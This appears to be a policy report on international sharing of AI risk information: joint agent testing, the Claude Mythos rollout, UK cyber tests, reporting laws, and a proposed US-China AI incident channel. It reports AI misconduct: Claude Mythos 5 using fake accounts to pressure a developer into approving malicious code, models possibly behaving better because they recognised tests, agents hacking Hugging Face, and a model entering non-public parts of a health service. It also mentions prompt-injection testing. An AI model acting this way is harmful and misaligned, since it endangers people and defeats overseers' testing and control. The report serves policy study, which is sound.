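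These figures overstate how dangerous the agents were, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or couldn't use its tools. Lack of skill could also make a model look safe. The Canadian team found that hidden instructions in Farsi often had less effect than English ones, apparently because the models weren't capable enough to follow them, and it expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they improve.

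In the hacking part of the test, faults in the simulated computers appeared in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. An institute that missed these faults could have reported that a model was less capable than it was. Comparing methods therefore helps institutes prepare to share warnings. But the tests themselves gave little warning, since anyone could download most of the models and none was tested as a secret new system.

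Taking part also didn't necessarily teach an institute to run such tests alone. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no record that Kenya or Canada had run a model in any of the three tests. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third test, but Singapore ran them. It is unclear whether Kenya and Canada chose this role. The models that Singapore used as automatic judges disagreed with human reviewers most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the institutes best able to notice the errors had little control over the judging.

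### What to share and what to withhold

Thurnherr proposes that the British and American institutes share information with the network unless it contains a company's secrets or, if leaked, would help someone build more powerful models or misuse existing ones. They might still give a close ally information they withhold from the network. They would decide unclear cases individually.

| Share | Decide case by case | Withhold from the network |
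|---|---|---|
| Lessons on running an institute | Early research results | Test results before a model's release |
| Standards for testing and managing risk | Forecasts of risks and capabilities | Access to models before release |
| Testing software | Detailed testing methods | Reports of cyberattacks on AI companies |
| Definitions of an AI incident | Test results after release | Model weights and other company secrets |

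Sharing the items in the first column has clear benefits and few drawbacks. If governments test models in similar ways, companies face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to the country with the weakest rules. Institutes also avoid repeating each other's work, although Thurnherr warns that they could all have the same blind spots if they use the same methods.

The middle column is harder. A method for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities also shows people how to misuse the model, and competitors can learn from test results which research is worth pursuing. Leaks from the last column would do the most damage, and they would also anger the companies, which mostly give the institutes information voluntarily and could stop.

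A problem with this scheme is that it puts the most urgent information in the last column. A test result is most useful to other governments before a model's release, while they still have time to prepare. By contrast, an institute could simply publish definitions and software. The network has so far kept mostly to the first column, so its members can cooperate smoothly for years without learning much about the newest models.

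Canada's institute would share somewhat more with the network. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department, ISED, recommends openness by default, with different levels of detail for the public, trusted governments and developers. It suggests that testers could send jailbreak methods securely to the network's members and give the public only a general description. Besides preventing misuse, it recommends keeping some test questions secret because companies may train future models on published ones, which would make high scores meaningless.

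### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is an example of how information about a dangerous capability is shared in practice. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release the model to the public because of its hacking ability, and would instead give selected organisations access so they could repair their software first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the programme's launch page, lists partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software.

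Governments received very different amounts of information. Anthropic said it had briefed senior American officials before the launch, including some at the federal cybersecurity agency, according to the newsletter Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. ActuIA's *Claude Mythos* reports that the Federal Reserve, the US Treasury and the Bank of England also received briefings, but that no EU institution was known to have access to the model. The British institute was able to test it.

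| Recipient | What it received in the first weeks |
|---|---|
| The public | An announcement of what the model could do |
| About 50 organisations, mostly American companies | The model, to search their own software for flaws |
| US agencies and the Bank of England | Briefings |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | The model, for testing |
| European Commission | No access, despite asking |

According to *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, the Commission said it had tried for weeks to get access, and the EU also pressed the American government for talks. The Dutch cybersecurity agency complained that the impact of the flaws was "difficult to verify without technical details", according to Gizmodo's *European Cyber Agencies Feel Left Out of Anthropic’s Spooky AI Party*. The same details could have helped attackers, so this is another example of Carnegie and Carson's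 disclosure dilemma.

Europeans still had some protection despite being left out, because when Apple or Microsoft repairs a flaw, its customers everywhere get the update. But European governments could not use the model to check software that only they use, or judge for themselves how urgently to prepare.

The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe’s AI safety apparatus* argues that Anthropic was willing to cooperate with Europe, since it had signed the EU's code of practice for AI companies. It says the EU lacked a body with the technical skill of the British institute, which had £100 million in public funding and a record of testing models. That probably explains part of the difference between Britain and the EU, but it wasn't only Anthropic's choice. TeckNexus' *Anthropic Mythos Model* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had opposed, on security grounds,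 a plan to give about 70 more organisations access. Meanwhile, OpenAI offered the Commission its own cybersecurity model and briefings from its engineers.

Later evidence mostly supported Anthropic's warning. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in June that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and announced that about 150 more organisations would join. The British institute tested the model on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into. An early version succeeded in three of ten attempts and a later version in six of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The later version also broke into a simulated industrial control system, which no earlier model had done.

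The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026. It found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but it could not tell how much better the model was at finding them. The 10,000 flaws don't show this, because 50 well-equipped organisations searching hard would have found many flaws even with a weaker model.

Restricting Mythos gave its users a head start, but perhaps a short one, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also broke into the 32-step network in three of ten attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the UK institute's view that more than one model family was making such gains. The institute published these results, so the European Commission could learn something about Mythos that it could not test for itself.

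### Waiting for Washington

The British institute then lost its privileged position for a time. Anthropic launched a successor, Claude Mythos 5.1, on 1 September 2026 without giving the institute early access. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, similar American bodies had access, but the institute missed testing an Anthropic model before release for the first time.

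Later that month it emerged that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back from the British testers until American officials had examined them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an official who told Politico this was "Because they're American companies". The administration wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models. Earlier in the year, it had stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

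A government has some reason to fix its own systems first, since every additional recipient could leak. But Britain runs much of the same software, and its institute might notice dangers that American testers miss. The institute is the best-funded government body that regularly tests such models, according to Bloomberg, as cited in Stan (2026), *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*. The episode also weakens The Decoder's explanation of Europe's exclusion from Mythos, because technical skill helped Britain get access but could not guarantee it.

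On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute would be able to test the latest models before release after all. Asked whether this would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner who criticised the original decision, said in September that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing compulsory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. A British law could keep an untested model off the British market, but it would do little about a model that a company offers only to American organisations.

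Other governments also know little about what the American review involves. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary framework for testing leading models before release. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to disclose information about it. An ally that doesn't know which dangers officials test for, or what result would worry them, can't tell how reassured to be when a model passes.

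The government could keep the test questions secret and still publish the general method, as the Canadian institute recommends. American officials have been open about other parts of their work. Their AI standards centre supplied the version of a hacking benchmark that the network used in its third joint test, and has published a template for reporting results.

### Publishing a danger found in another country's models

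On 1 December 2026 the British institute published a report on the hacking abilities of OpenAI's models. It had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, its hardest yet. Security specialists had reviewed the design and nobody had deliberately added vulnerabilities, according to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 attempts without human help. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports.

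The test left out some obstacles a real attacker would face. The institute switched off the safeguards that normally make the model refuse such tasks, no security staff were defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. Testing without safeguards is still reasonable because it measures what someone could do after getting around them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their defences, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

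A government had thus warned the whole world about a dangerous capability in another country's product within weeks of its release. This was easier than warning about an unreleased model. In Ding's model of competing laboratories, a warning is risky because it hints at hidden progress, but by December OpenAI's rivals could already use GPT-6.2 Astra and judge its strength. In Thurnherr's scheme, results published after release belong in the middle column. The institute also needs companies' cooperation for this kind of work, which involves testing a model without its safeguards.

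Testing can itself cause incidents. During one of the institute's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both Anthropic and the institute found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, but they disagreed about why newer models had behaved better. The newer models might have been trained better, or they might have recognised that they were being tested. If they did recognise the tests, governments could share accurate reports of good behaviour and all be misled.

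### What the law requires companies to report

Laws in Europe and the United States now require companies to report some of what they know, but mainly to the authority that made the rule.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The code of practice, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others have signed, sets deadlines for a first report. Companies have two days if an incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, and ten if someone has died. They must also give the AI Office a report on each new model's risks and the measures taken against them.

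Article 78 of the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information in these reports. European regulators may share confidential material with regulators elsewhere only if the two sides have an agreement that protects it well enough, and even then the Act does not require them to share it.

California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Every three months, the largest developers must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries are unusual and valuable because they can cover models that a company never releases. But the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The office may pass incident reports to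 the federal government, the legislature and other state agencies, but the law does not provide for sharing information with other countries. New York passed a similar law in December 2025, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

Suppose thieves steal the weights of a Californian company's most powerful model, but nobody has been hurt yet. If the company sells the model in Europe and has signed the code, it must tell the AI Office within five days. California does not require a report until the theft leads to harm. Nobody has to tell Japan, Kenya or any other country where the thieves might use the model, whereas a nuclear accident that threatened those countries would trigger a duty to notify them. The European duties apply to models on the European market, so the company might not have to report to the AI Office if it had offered the model only to selected American partners, as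 Anthropic did at first with Mythos.

### Three scientific assessments

Governments also support shared scientific reports on AI, partly in the hope that experts can agree on the dangers even when officials can't.

The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has appeared in two full editions, in January 2025 and February 2026. About 100 experts worked on each, with advisers nominated by some 30 countries and several international organisations. The United States backed the first edition but not the second. The report reviews existing research and includes no tests of its own. For example, a late note in the first edition on OpenAI's o3 model discussed test scores that the company had announced a month earlier. Officials in countries without an AI institute can still learn a great deal from the report, and governments that accept its findings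 at least start from the same facts.

The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets out agreed priorities for AI safety research. Its more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, staff of the Chinese companies Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, and officials from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes. Few other documents on AI safety have had contributions from so many competing Chinese and Western companies. The contributors agreed, for example, on the need for tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and for shared reporting of serious cyberattacks that use AI.

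Most of the evidence in the main report was already public. A companion report on managing AI agents comes closer to offering new information because it draws on leading developers' accounts of how they limit what agents can do and monitor them. Neither report includes confidential test results or descriptions of undisclosed accidents. Bengio and colleagues point out that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so more research will not help much if companies lack reasons to use it.

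The United Nations created a third body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals, and no more than two may come from the same country. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, with the United States casting one of the two votes against. The panel gives a say to many countries that have no institute and no place in the network. But it is limited to summarising existing research in a yearly report, does not cover military uses, and cannot require companies or governments to provide information.

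Yearly reports on this subject also go out of date quickly. The second *International AI Safety Report* came out two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and by the end of the year OpenAI's models had beaten the British institute's hardest test.

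## The US-China channel for AI incidents

China is outside the network of AI institutes, so the United States and China need another way to warn each other about a dangerous AI system. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a direct channel for AI incidents. Each announced the channel in a single sentence that did not explain how it would work.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the two sides issued separate statements and reached no major agreement. MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) says the meeting stalled because the political and technical members of the two delegations did not match up. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping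 agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The two governments held no further formal talks on AI risks until 2026.

President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese spokesman announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The announcement included no agenda or date, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks on a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state groups.

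On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security.

Trump and Xi met in Washington four days later. The White House published the results late on 25 September and the Chinese government followed on the 26th. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts:

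| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| The talks | The two countries "established" a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | They agreed on the establishment of an "AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | They agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | They agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

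The main difference is that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", while the Chinese government kept "AI". Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because it makes the intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting an incident could argue that an ordinary model did not qualify. That argument would be weak, because Trump uses the new term for AI in general.

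More importantly, both governments promised to exchange views and open a channel, but neither promised to send anything through it. The Chinese release also mentioned a separate plan for the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026).

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported a speech on 10 November in which Bessent described the American plans. He expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping "human judgment firmly in command", and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. China's public summary of the September agreement had not mentioned testing or human judgment.

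The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control. The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's account does not mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that more than a week later neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

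It is unclear whether the Shenzhen meeting was the promised November exchange, though The Korea Times had expected it to be. Neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's reported remarks mention a separate session of the AI dialogue or any rules for the incident channel. If the exchange was the presidents' hour together, they can't have settled many details, because they also discussed trade, Taiwan and other subjects.

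### What the governments have not explained

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote in September that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that this was still true on 17 November. At least four questions remain open:

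- **Which events count?** Bessent has spoken of "serious" incidents. An official who learns of a stolen model or a near miss can't tell from this whether to report it.
- **Who staffs the channel?** The person who receives a warning must understand AI well enough to judge it and have enough authority to wake a minister.
- **How fast must a side answer?** Bessent wants swift warnings, but neither government has published a deadline for sending one or replying to it.
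- **What follows an alert?** The receiving government might have to help, keep the message secret from its companies, or do nothing.

The first question is probably the most important. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one country could mistake the other's technical failure for an attack.

### How researchers would run the channel

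After the May summit, Karson and Koh, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a provisional design for the channel. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends making it voluntary, so that neither government has to accept an enforceable duty in order to join. The channel would be limited to the United States and China, because they have the most advanced models and a larger group would be harder to coordinate.

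The channel would carry only technical facts about dangers that both countries share, including malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and misuse by non-state groups. The two governments would not use it to argue about who was responsible or to discuss attacks clearly attributed to a state. These limits should keep political quarrels from delaying information that engineers need.

Karson and Koh also want staff to exchange routine messages between emergencies. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, similarly argue that the two governments need to make a habit of talking. The unanswered calls on earlier crisis lines support this advice. Karson and Koh add that the line between the two defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice for a call, which makes it nearly useless during a fast-moving cyberattack.

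They would put the channel in civilian agencies because political disputes often interrupt military contacts. The US State Department could run it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. China's Foreign Ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator. But the evidence for choosing civilian agencies is mixed, since the Russian defence ministry kept exchanging nuclear notices with Washington during the first year of the war in Ukraine. Regular practice with the channel may matter more than which agency runs it.

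MacCarthy and Schonander agree that the wider AI talks should be modest and technical. They would leave out chip export controls, policy on open-source models and access to American models, since a dispute over any of these could stop the talks. They would also send senior officials and technical experts together, to avoid repeating the mismatch in Geneva.

### Deciding what to report

The proposals differ more on which incidents to report. Karson and Koh define incidents broadly, while *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, a short undated memo, suggests numerical thresholds.

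| | Karson and Koh | The memo |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | An AI failure, compromise or misuse that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response | Death or serious harm to more than one person, losses above $200,000, or disruption of critical infrastructure for more than an hour |
| Deadline | None given | 48 hours |
| Contents | Technical facts | The model's description, what failed, whether anyone has contained it, the harm and the planned response |
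| Follow-up | Depends on the incident | Developers from both countries review the report |

The memo's reporting thresholds are easy to apply, but they are too low and would trigger some reports too late. A single fraud using an AI system could cost more than $200,000, so governments might have to send each other many reports about ordinary crime. Yet they would not have to report the theft of a very dangerous model until someone had used it to cause harm.

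Karson and Koh's definition can cover a danger before anyone is hurt. But officials must judge whether an incident needs a "large-scale response", and a government that wants to stay silent can decide that it doesn't. The nuclear accident convention has the same weakness.

Lim and Kok report that in July 2026 about 700 autonomous OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. This would probably fit Karson and Koh's definition if stopping the agents required an urgent response across many organisations. Whether it qualified under the memo would depend on the damage.

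OpenAI also disclosed that in June one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during a training and testing exercise. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records. On these facts, neither rule would require a report. But other developers could learn a lot from the incident, so the two governments could discuss such near misses in their routine exchanges.

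A better trigger might combine actual harm with the risk of spread, as the health regulations do. For example, each side could promise to warn the other whenever a powerful model is outside its owner's control and could reach the other country's networks. Officials could then act before they knew how much damage the model would cause.

### An invented incident

To see how the two reporting rules would work, suppose criminals steal an American company's newest, unreleased model and use it to attack networks in both countries.

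| Hours since the company noticed the theft | Invented event | The memo's limits | Karson and Koh's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company tells the US government that the model's weights are gone | Not met | Probably met |
| 20 | The model shuts down a hospital group's computers in Ohio for 40 minutes | Not met unless patients are seriously harmed or losses pass $200,000 | Met |
| 26 | The model stops the cranes at a Chinese port for three hours | Met after one hour | Met |
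| 30 | Chinese investigators trace the attack to the American model, running on servers in Virginia | Already met | Already met |

By hour 30, Chinese officials know that an American model on American servers has attacked a Chinese port. They could reasonably suspect the American government. American officials know that criminals stole the model, but they may not have heard about the attack.

The most useful American message would say that the model is stolen and that the government is not operating it. It would also list the servers the thieves have used, describe the signs of an attack, and name someone to contact. The Chinese reply could add the addresses and methods seen at the port, which might help the Americans protect other hospitals.

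Under the memo's proposal, the Americans would also send a model card, a summary of the model's abilities and limits. This would be a mistake for an unreleased model because it would show Beijing how far the company had progressed, and arguments over what to include could delay the warning. An engineer at the port needs to know which traffic to block and has little use for the model's test scores.

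China would find a warning about the theft much more convincing if the Americans sent it at hour 5, before anything had happened in China. After the port attack, a guilty government would also claim that criminals were responsible for the theft. Shutting down the servers would not prove innocence either, because an attacker could do the same. States therefore have a strong reason to report a theft without waiting for harm.

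It also shows why 48 hours is too long. Under the memo, a report on the port attack could arrive as late as hour 74. In the British institute's hardest test, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in as little as 5 hours and 18 minutes. At that speed, one copy could break into nine such networks one after another in 48 hours, and thieves with the weights could run many copies. Real networks have defenders, which the simulated one lacked, but a warning helps them only if it arrives in time.

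The plan is most likely to fail if American intelligence suspects that the thieves work for the Chinese government. Karson and Koh would handle attacks clearly attributed to a state elsewhere, but in the first hours nobody may know who was responsible. American officials would also worry that a warning might alert the thieves that they had been detected. Officials could omit from the warning how they had discovered the theft and whom they suspected, but deciding what to omit could take hours unless they had agreed on it beforehand.

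The warning also depends on the company telling the government that its model weights were stolen. California does not require a report until the theft leads to harm, so the government might not learn of the theft when it happens. Without a domestic duty to report, the government could have no warning to send, even through a well-run international channel.

### Obstacles between Washington and Beijing

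The two governments are trying to build this channel while accusing each other of serious wrongdoing. On 8 September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The companies included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, and China called the accusation "groundless", according to Lim and Kok.

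This dispute would make it harder to report a stolen model. An American official might treat distillation and the theft of a model's weights as part of the same Chinese effort, even though distillation uses the model's answers and a thief who takes the weights has the model itself. A Chinese official might suspect that an American warning was a trap to make China admit that it had the model.

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The rules also cover chips in foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. After the summit, Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American companies to stay ahead.

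The Chinese government did not cancel the presidents' meeting over the chip rules. This is a little encouraging, since it had cancelled military talks over earlier disputes. But Xi was hosting a regional summit and had his own reasons to welcome Trump. It would be a better sign if junior officials kept exchanging technical messages after a similar dispute.

On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. The draft exempts technology that companies have already made public, but a company might hesitate to send a detailed account of how an unreleased agent had failed, in case this counted as exporting technology. The government could solve this by exempting incident reports sent through the channel.

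A Chinese rule on software flaws creates another difficulty. Since September 2021, companies have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours. The rule also bars people from sharing details of unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. If a Chinese company discovered that a stolen model was using an unknown flaw in its software to break into American hospitals' systems, it would have to tell its own government promptly but could not share details of the unpublished flaw with the hospitals.

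The rule also makes American officials less willing to share. In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso reported that flaws sent to the Chinese industry ministry also reach an organisation connected to China's civilian intelligence service. If the United States described an unpatched flaw through the channel, Chinese spies might use it before American companies could fix it. The Americans could often send a temporary way to block attacks instead, but a clever reader might work out the flaw from it.

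American secrecy is an obstacle too. The Trump administration won't describe its framework for testing advanced models, so Chinese officials, like America's allies, have to guess which results would worry US officials. That makes it harder for the US and China to agree on what counts as a serious incident.

Both governments also seem to fear some of the same things. Karson and Koh point out that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and that Xi has warned about "technological loss of control". The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview appears to have made the Trump administration take AI risks more seriously. Shared fear should make China less likely to demand concessions for taking part, because it would lose protection by staying out.

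### Which safety work is safest to share

Bessent's plans go beyond incident reports, so the governments also have to decide which areas of safety work they can discuss. Bucknall and colleagues favour shared protocols and research on verification over joint testing. The table applies their reasoning to subjects the two countries might discuss.

| Subject | What it could reveal | Suitable starting point? |
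|---|---|---|
| A common report form and definitions of incidents | Very little beyond each side's priorities | Yes |
| Research on ways to check an AI agreement | Little, if researchers use their own test equipment | Yes |
| General advice on testing models | Little, if experts already know the methods | Yes, with limits |
| Joint tests of hacking or biological abilities | Dangerous methods and what each government knows | Not at first |
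| Inspection of a working data centre | Computing power, security and possibly the models | Only under a wider agreement |

"Best practices" for testing could fall into the third or fourth row. Advice to give a model enough time and the right tools during a test is already public. Specific instructions that make a model produce a better cyberattack would help attackers as well as testers. Officials would need technical experts in the room to notice when a discussion moved from one to the other.

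Work on verification is particularly valuable because it could make later agreements possible. Researchers might look for a way to show that a data centre is not training a new model, without revealing what else its computers are doing. They could develop such a tool together at low risk on machines that contain no secrets, but using it to inspect a real data centre would be much more sensitive.

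### Does the channel help a rival or do nothing?

Some sceptics object to cooperation because they think it will help China catch up. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in a September essay that Americans and everyone else would be in "grave danger" if China took the lead, as Lim and Kok report. Even an incident report without technical secrets can contain clues about a company's progress, and an intelligence service could learn a good deal from several years of such clues.

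The strength of this objection depends on what information the governments share. In the hypothetical incident, criminals already have the model and China has already seen it in use. A list of servers to block would tell China very little about how to build AI, but it could prevent further attacks and a mistaken Chinese response. The objection is much stronger against sharing model cards or early warnings about undisclosed research. A voluntary channel lets each government withhold those, but it also lets each hide incidents that the other needs to know about.

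Others expect the channel to achieve little. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the mechanism was easy to achieve but might not be used effectively. He also noted that the plan did not include private companies, and he expected little change in the competition between the two countries. Past experience supports his doubts. The Geneva talks produced no concrete agreement, and American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

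The slow start also supports the sceptics' case. The Moscow-Washington line was working about ten weeks after the two governments signed the 1963 memorandum, which already set out the equipment and routes. More than seven weeks after the September announcement, the American and Chinese governments had not said who would staff their AI channel. They might have settled this privately, but companies can't prepare to use a procedure they don't know about.

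Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, gives the best case for going ahead with the channel. He told Lim and Kok that it requires only that the two countries accept that both are vulnerable, not that they have strategic trust. Agreed contacts and procedures could help them clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis, even if they competed as hard as before.

The two governments could show that they are serious about the channel without revealing any secrets, by naming the offices responsible, announcing that test messages are getting through, and holding a joint exercise based on an invented incident. If they have done none of this after a year, the sceptics are probably right that the channel is only a gesture.

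### Staged sharing in a treaty on superintelligence

Even a good incident channel would alert governments to some dangers only after they had appeared. Some researchers want a treaty to stop companies and states from building superintelligence until they know how to do it safely. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a coalition led by the United States and China.

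Treaty members would have to reveal far more than they would through the incident channel. They would declare large groups of AI chips, put them in facilities that inspectors could monitor, and allow checks on how they were used. Small training runs could continue freely, medium-sized ones would need advance notice and monitoring, and the largest would be illegal. The treaty would also restrict research that brought superintelligence closer or made cheating harder to detect.

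Governments could share this information in stages. They might first exchange the total number of chips they have, then the locations of their data centres, and finally what the chips are used for. Each government would move to the next stage only after checking the other's last declaration. If one side cheated early, the other would have revealed less than if it had shared everything at once.

Staging does not remove the hardest choices. A list of data centres could be used to choose targets in a war, and the most revealing inspections would come after each side had given up some of its secrecy. To enforce a ban on dangerous research, governments would also need to tell inspectors which methods to look for, and a detailed list of promising methods would help anyone who wanted to break the ban.

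An AI treaty would have a better chance than the staged American plan for atomic energy in 1946 if the United States and China took matching steps at the same time. Even that would be difficult, because the United States has more advanced chips, so China would be accepting limits while behind. Chinese negotiators might ask for access to chips or safe AI systems in return, the kind of bargain MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep out of the current talks.
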